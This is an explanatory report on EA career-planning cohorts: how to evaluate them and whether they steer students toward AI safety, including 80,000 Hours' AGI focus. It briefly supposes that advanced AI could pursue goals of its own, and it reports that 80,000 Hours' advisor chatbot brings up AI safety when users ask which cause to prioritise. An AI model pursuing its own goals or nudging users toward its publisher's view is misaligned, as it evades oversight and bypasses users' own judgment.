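The organisation concluded that one-to-one calls were probably a better focus than courses for most local groups, because they need less preparation and seemed to help each person more. Organisers in the 2020 survey also preferred one-to-ones. Neither source is strong, but adding one-to-ones to a cohort takes little work. High Impact Medicine couldn't tell whether its introductory fellowship or its one-to-ones had mattered, because everyone whose career change it had helped with had done both.

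Researchers have studied ordinary career counselling much more than these programs. Brown and Ryan Krane (2000) pooled 62 studies with 7,725 participants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, which means the average person who got help scored higher than about 63% of people who didn't. An earlier analysis of 47 studies found an effect of 0.30. These gains are modest but useful. However, the studies mostly measured outcomes such as how decided or confident people felt about a career, not which jobs they took or how much good they did.

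Brown and Ryan Krane also identified five ingredients of effective programs: written exercises, individual feedback, information about jobs, role models and help with building support. A planning cohort includes written exercises and at least some of the others. But when Whiston, Li and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis in *Effectiveness of career choice interventions*, they only partly confirmed the list. *What is best practice in careers education?*, a review from the CDAA, an Australian association of careers professionals, reports that three other ingredients had more effect: support from a counsellor, clarifying one's values, and learning how to make career decisions. The planning course covers values and decision-making, but a cohort led by a peer can't offer a counsellor's support, which is another reason to include a conversation with an experienced adviser.

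Some evidence supports meeting in groups. A 2003 meta-analysis by Whiston and colleagues found little difference between individual counselling, group counselling and career courses. Computer-based programs did worse, but computers have changed a great deal since then. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) pooled 14 newer studies with 1,721 participants, but it also looked at psychological outcomes, and some of the studies had weak designs.

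### A follow-up plan for a small group

A student group can't run a large trial, but it can easily do better than most of the programs above. *Career Planning Intensive* suggests meeting again after one, three and twelve months. The twelve-month check-in matters most, and it is also the one that groups are most likely to forget, because the organisers may have graduated. For a program with 12 participants, a workable plan would be:

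1. Before the first meeting, ask everyone what they are most likely to do next and how likely each option is. Ruta might put 60% on an actuarial internship. Ask for an email address that will still work after graduation, and for permission to get in touch in a year and look at their LinkedIn profile.
2. At the last meeting, set aside ten minutes for a short survey before the discussion starts. Agathon's organisers tried to do this after the fellows had split into small groups, as Elmore remembers it, and fewer than half responded. Send the survey to people who dropped out as well, and ask them why they left.
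3. After a month, hold a group call and note who has taken the next step in their plan.
4. After a year, have someone who didn't run the cohort call each participant for 15 minutes. They should first ask what the person is doing now and what influenced that, without mentioning the program. Only then should they bring up the original answers and ask how likely the person would have been to do the same thing without it.
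5. Send two reminders to anyone who doesn't reply, the second with a single question. High Impact Medicine's *July 2023 Impact Survey Findings* also suggest paying people for their time or offering a one-page survey. If someone still doesn't answer, check LinkedIn, but record only their job and leave the cause blank.
6. Publish how many people applied, started, finished and answered, and give the lowest and highest possible share who changed plans.

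The calls would take three hours and the whole plan perhaps six, about a tenth of the time needed to run the program. Before the program starts, the group should choose who is responsible for the twelve-month calls. Von Knebel and colleagues planned to check LinkedIn after about six months and interview some participants. A reader asked in November 2024 whether they had done so, and there seems to be no public answer.

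Groups don't need a complicated score for impact. With 12 participants, it is better to describe each case in a few sentences. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) developed a score in which one point is roughly the value of an additional top candidate taking an average job at an effective animal charity. It credited its course with five points so far, based partly on interviews and partly on rougher estimates. Impact Academy, which trains people for high-impact careers, invented a similar measure. Such scores may be useful to an organisation comparing several programs.

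A group with more good applicants than places could also choose participants by lottery and follow up with the applicants who missed out, for comparison. One group's results wouldn't prove much. If six of 12 participants and three of 12 applicants who missed out changed their plans, a gap at least that large would appear about 40% of the time even if the program did nothing. Ten groups that asked the same questions and combined their answers could learn much more.

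## Whether the programs steer students towards AI safety and governance

Critics argue that programs like these invite students to plan their own careers but steer them into a few jobs in AI safety or AI governance (work on the laws, policies and institutions that control AI). To show this, a critic would need evidence that graduates concentrate in those fields and that something other than good arguments led them there. A program where eight of ten participants chose AI might have worked well if each could explain why, while one where only three did would not have worked well if all three were copying their facilitator.

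Nobody seems to have published the share of planning-cohort graduates who go into AI. The few known results don't suggest that many do. None of the published answers from Agathon fellows mentions AI, and no one at Schwarzman switched completely from what they had been considering. This is far too little evidence to show whether the programs steer students towards AI, so most of the argument is about how they could narrow students' choices.

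### How a cohort can narrow

The materials could steer students towards AI safety and governance. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the top problem since 2016, and the workbook links to its ranking just before participants make their own. Participants who get 15 minutes for this section, as in the Intensive, may well copy the list and change a few items.

Facilitators can unintentionally narrow the range of careers that participants consider. Many facilitators come from the local EA group, and one who hopes to work in AI safety may know five people in that field and nobody who works on malaria. Participants who ask that facilitator for introductions will then meet people in AI safety.

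Selection may narrow the range of interests in a cohort before the program starts. A program that expects applicants to have done an introductory course recruits from people who finished that course and liked it enough to come back. If introductory courses mostly keep people who favour AI safety and governance, planning cohorts will mostly consist of them too.

Dropout can have the same effect even if every facilitator is neutral. Suppose 20 people start a program, 6 of them favour AI, and nobody changes their mind. Five of the 6 who favour AI finish, but only 5 of the other 14 do. The share favouring AI has risen from 30% to 50%, and an organiser who compared the first meeting with the last might conclude that the program had persuaded people. Those who favoured something else may have been more likely to leave because nobody else in the room shared their interests, or the difference may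 be luck. If everyone were equally likely to drop out, a rise at least this large would still happen about 7% of the time.

The organiser can then widen the gap. If they invite only the five AI enthusiasts to conferences and ask them to facilitate next year, people interested in AI will have gone from 30% of those who started to 100% of those still involved.

### What happened at Columbia and Harvard

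In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group recalls asking the five students in his cohort, in their final week, which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose global health, one chose climate change, and two chose AI safety, although they had no background in AI. He says he put his time into getting the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three.

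He came to regret this. He thinks something has probably gone wrong if a newcomer with no background in AI decides after one introductory course that it is the top priority, though he says much the same about any unconventional cause. Three months after he got involved himself, he attended a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He went home convinced, and people in EA approved. When he later had doubts, he found that he had to justify them in a way that people who prioritised AI safety did not have to justify their view.

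He also describes a slower process in which people who like the weeks on AI and human extinction stay in the group, while people who came for global health or animal welfare may decide they don't belong.

The account describes an introductory program rather than a planning cohort. The author admits that his tone was more aggressive than he intended and that he exaggerated his week-by-week description of the course. He knows other groups only from talking to organisers at selective US universities. He also suspects he overestimates facilitators' influence, because people who become very involved probably had similar views to begin with. If so, facilitators change few people's minds, and the concentration arises mostly because people who already held those views stay.

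A planning cohort is probably less risky than a retreat, since participants have a week between meetings to read objections and talk to people outside EA. But cohorts can have the same problem with follow-up. One reply to the post suggests this is because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

The Agathon fellowship at Harvard advertised help with finding the right career for each person, then quickly moved on to doing the most good and to priority paths, the careers that 80,000 Hours ranks among the most impactful for people who suit them. The career guide linked the two aims by arguing that helping others is what makes people happy. Elmore had found this sensible when she read it, but it sounded like "a convenient assertion" when she taught it. Her fellows were graduate students, and many had commitments that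 made a priority path difficult. She thought the guide offered too little to anyone who couldn't or wouldn't take one.

She used the 2018 version of the guide, which 80,000 Hours heavily revised in 2023, so her complaint about its content may be out of date. Her complaint about the advertising still applies to any group that promises general career help and then teaches people to maximise their impact.

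### 80,000 Hours' focus on AI

Where graduates go for advice has mattered more since March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours promised to keep its existing material on other problems online, but said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would be choosier about listing such jobs.

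The head of 80,000 Hours' advising team told organisers that advisers would still talk to people interested in any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI. In 2024, 80,000 Hours was already holding only about one call for every seven applications (1,317 calls and 9,444 applications). By mid-2025 it had raised its bar for applicants in general, which cut calls by about 20%.

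EA organisers at the University of Chicago had been asking everyone who finished their fellowship to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. One organiser wrote that they were already uncomfortable with this, because they presented 80,000 Hours as a good source of advice on all kinds of EA careers while knowing how much it leaned towards AI. After the announcement, the organiser expected the group to stop sending new fellows there and wasn't sure where to send them instead.

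80,000 Hours has continued to focus on AI. In its May 2026 strategy, it calls catastrophic risks from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). It still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it changed its mind about the top problem. It explains in *Open position*, an advert for a new adviser, that the goal of a call is often "to change how someone thinks about a problem".

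Students now have another disadvantage. According to its current advising page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours focuses on people who can make a big difference soon, which often means people with at least five years of work experience. Students can still apply. But Ruta, a second-year student, is at a disadvantage both because she is inexperienced and because she is more interested in pandemics than in AI, although 80,000 Hours does include biological risks that AI makes worse.

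Ruta could use 80,000 Hours' AI advisor, a chatbot launched in September 2026 that requires no application. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Addison's experience, the advisor will help someone who asks for a job in animal welfare to find one, but will bring up AI safety if they ask which cause to prioritise. So she could reasonably use it to look for a next step, but should be more careful about using it to rank problems.

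### Is open advocacy better?

Some people welcomed the announcement because they thought that if 80,000 Hours already believed most of the best careers were in AI, it was better to say so than to seem open to everything. They have a point, since Ruta can allow for an adviser's opinions only if she knows about them.

An adviser who is open about a view still has to decide how hard to push it. Most therapists have opinions about their clients' lives but try to help clients reach their own decisions, and a career adviser could do the same. 80,000 Hours' openness about its views also doesn't help if a student group's posters promise open-ended career planning and don't mention AI.

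80,000 Hours also replies that its career guide and planning template remain useful to people who disagree with its priorities. This is mostly true, since Plans A, B and Z and the exercises on personal priorities and uncertainties work as well for malaria research as for AI safety. The new edition of the guide is less neutral, because it explains why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society", as 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* puts it. The articles on other problems will also become less useful if nobody updates them. A group can still use the exercises and find more recent reading elsewhere.

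### What if AI really is the most pressing problem?

Defenders can go further and argue that concentration is the correct result. If AI is the most pressing problem, graduates who reason well will tend to choose it, so the fact that many do is no reason to criticise the programs.

80,000 Hours has serious reasons for its ranking. It thinks that AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, and could arrive much sooner. Such systems could help people carry out coups or design weapons, or could pursue goals of their own, and only a few thousand people work on preventing these outcomes. Until January 2026, its explanation of the new strategy referred to "AGI by 2030". 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade" because it thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Other forecasters have since moved their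 predicted dates earlier.

Early dates make the problem more urgent, but they also leave less time for a student who needs to finish a degree and gain experience before they can help.

The ranking also depends on moral views. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, one commenter argued that putting risks to humanity's survival ahead of global health and animal welfare seems to require longtermism. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the risks are high enough to justify the focus without extreme assumptions, though the focus may require some concern for people who don't exist yet. When Ruta ranked her problems, she was unsure about this same moral question, which an AI forecast can't settle.

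Everyone she meets in AI safety agrees, but this is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately, because they learned the same arguments from each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which many researchers share funders, workplaces and friends, and in which people and money from EA dominate.

Even if AI is the most pressing problem, a particular student shouldn't necessarily work on it. 80,000 Hours itself says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should, and competition is one reason. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, reports in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* that it received 2,210 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. Three rounds earlier, it had received 878 applications. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*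 that many fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to complete one in 2026.

Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they preferred applicants who needed little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. In governance, organisations most lacked people who understood policy and had worked in government, which few students have done.

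A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Ruta thinks she has a 5% chance of getting a useful job in AI safety and a 40% chance in epidemic modelling, and would be equally effective in either. AI safety would have to be more than eight times as pressing to be the better choice. She may believe it is, but she can't conclude that just from seeing AI at the top of a list. The calculation is crude because it leaves out training, which could raise the 5%, and what she would do if she failed.

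*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) argues that placing someone in a role adds to the field only if that person wouldn't have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 AI safety training programs it looked at had published a comparison group. One former course leader quoted in the paper thought that people take such courses because they are already interested in the topic.

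The same may be true of planning cohorts. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* partly credits EA conferences and university groups for the early supply of people. But AI safety organisations now do a lot of their own recruiting. Kairos reports that its Pathfinder program for student organisers has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and it expected its mentoring program, SPAR, to accept more than 500 people in one round. A student who goes into AI safety after a planning cohort might well have found the field without it. That weakens both the critics' claim that cohorts steer people and the defenders' claim that they do much good by filling AI safety jobs.

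Organisers who want more students in AI safety can pursue that goal more directly by running a university group devoted to the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* suggests that such groups, when well run, can greatly increase the number of students who enter it. The group can recruit openly, and the planning program can then help people with whatever they want to work on.

### What organisers can do about it

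The easiest remedy is to advertise the programs honestly. Elmore planned to advertise any future fellowship as a way to find a career that does a lot of good. A group that uses 80,000 Hours materials could add that their publisher considers AI the most pressing problem and that participants are free to disagree. This will put off some people who want ordinary career advice. It may also attract more people who already prioritise AI, so organisers might have to work harder to recruit a mixed cohort.

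Organisers should also record each person's ranking of problems before the program and at the end. Participants should write the first ranking before they open 80,000 Hours' list, even though it will be less informed. With names on the rankings, the organiser in the 20-person example would see that nobody had changed their mind and would know to ask why people left. Each ranking takes about five minutes. Some participants may write what they think the facilitator wants to read, so it is better if someone else collects the forms.

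When a student chooses AI, the facilitator should ask why before helping them apply for anything. The Columbia author wishes experienced members did this more often, and acknowledges it may change some people's minds. The facilitator could ask which argument persuaded the student, what the best objection is, and whether they have discussed it with anyone outside EA. Asking everyone the same questions, whatever they chose, is fairer, but at ten minutes per person this takes 40 minutes in a cohort of four, nearly half of a 90-minute meeting.

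Equal follow-up means offering everyone the same invitations and conversation afterwards. The conversations take little time, but finding opportunities takes longer, because an organiser who knows several AI safety fellowships may have to search for an equivalent in global health.

Organisers should also tell participants about more than one advising service. Probably Good has reopened its one-to-one advising to people at all career stages, and it suggests that people who can't choose between it and 80,000 Hours apply to both. Animal Advocacy Careers is an option for people who want to help animals. Students who apply to more services will get more rejections, which can discourage someone who has only just made a plan, so organisers should warn them in advance that 80,000 Hours turns down most applicants. Ruta should probably start with Probably Good, but she could still apply to 80,000 Hours,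 since the form takes about ten minutes.
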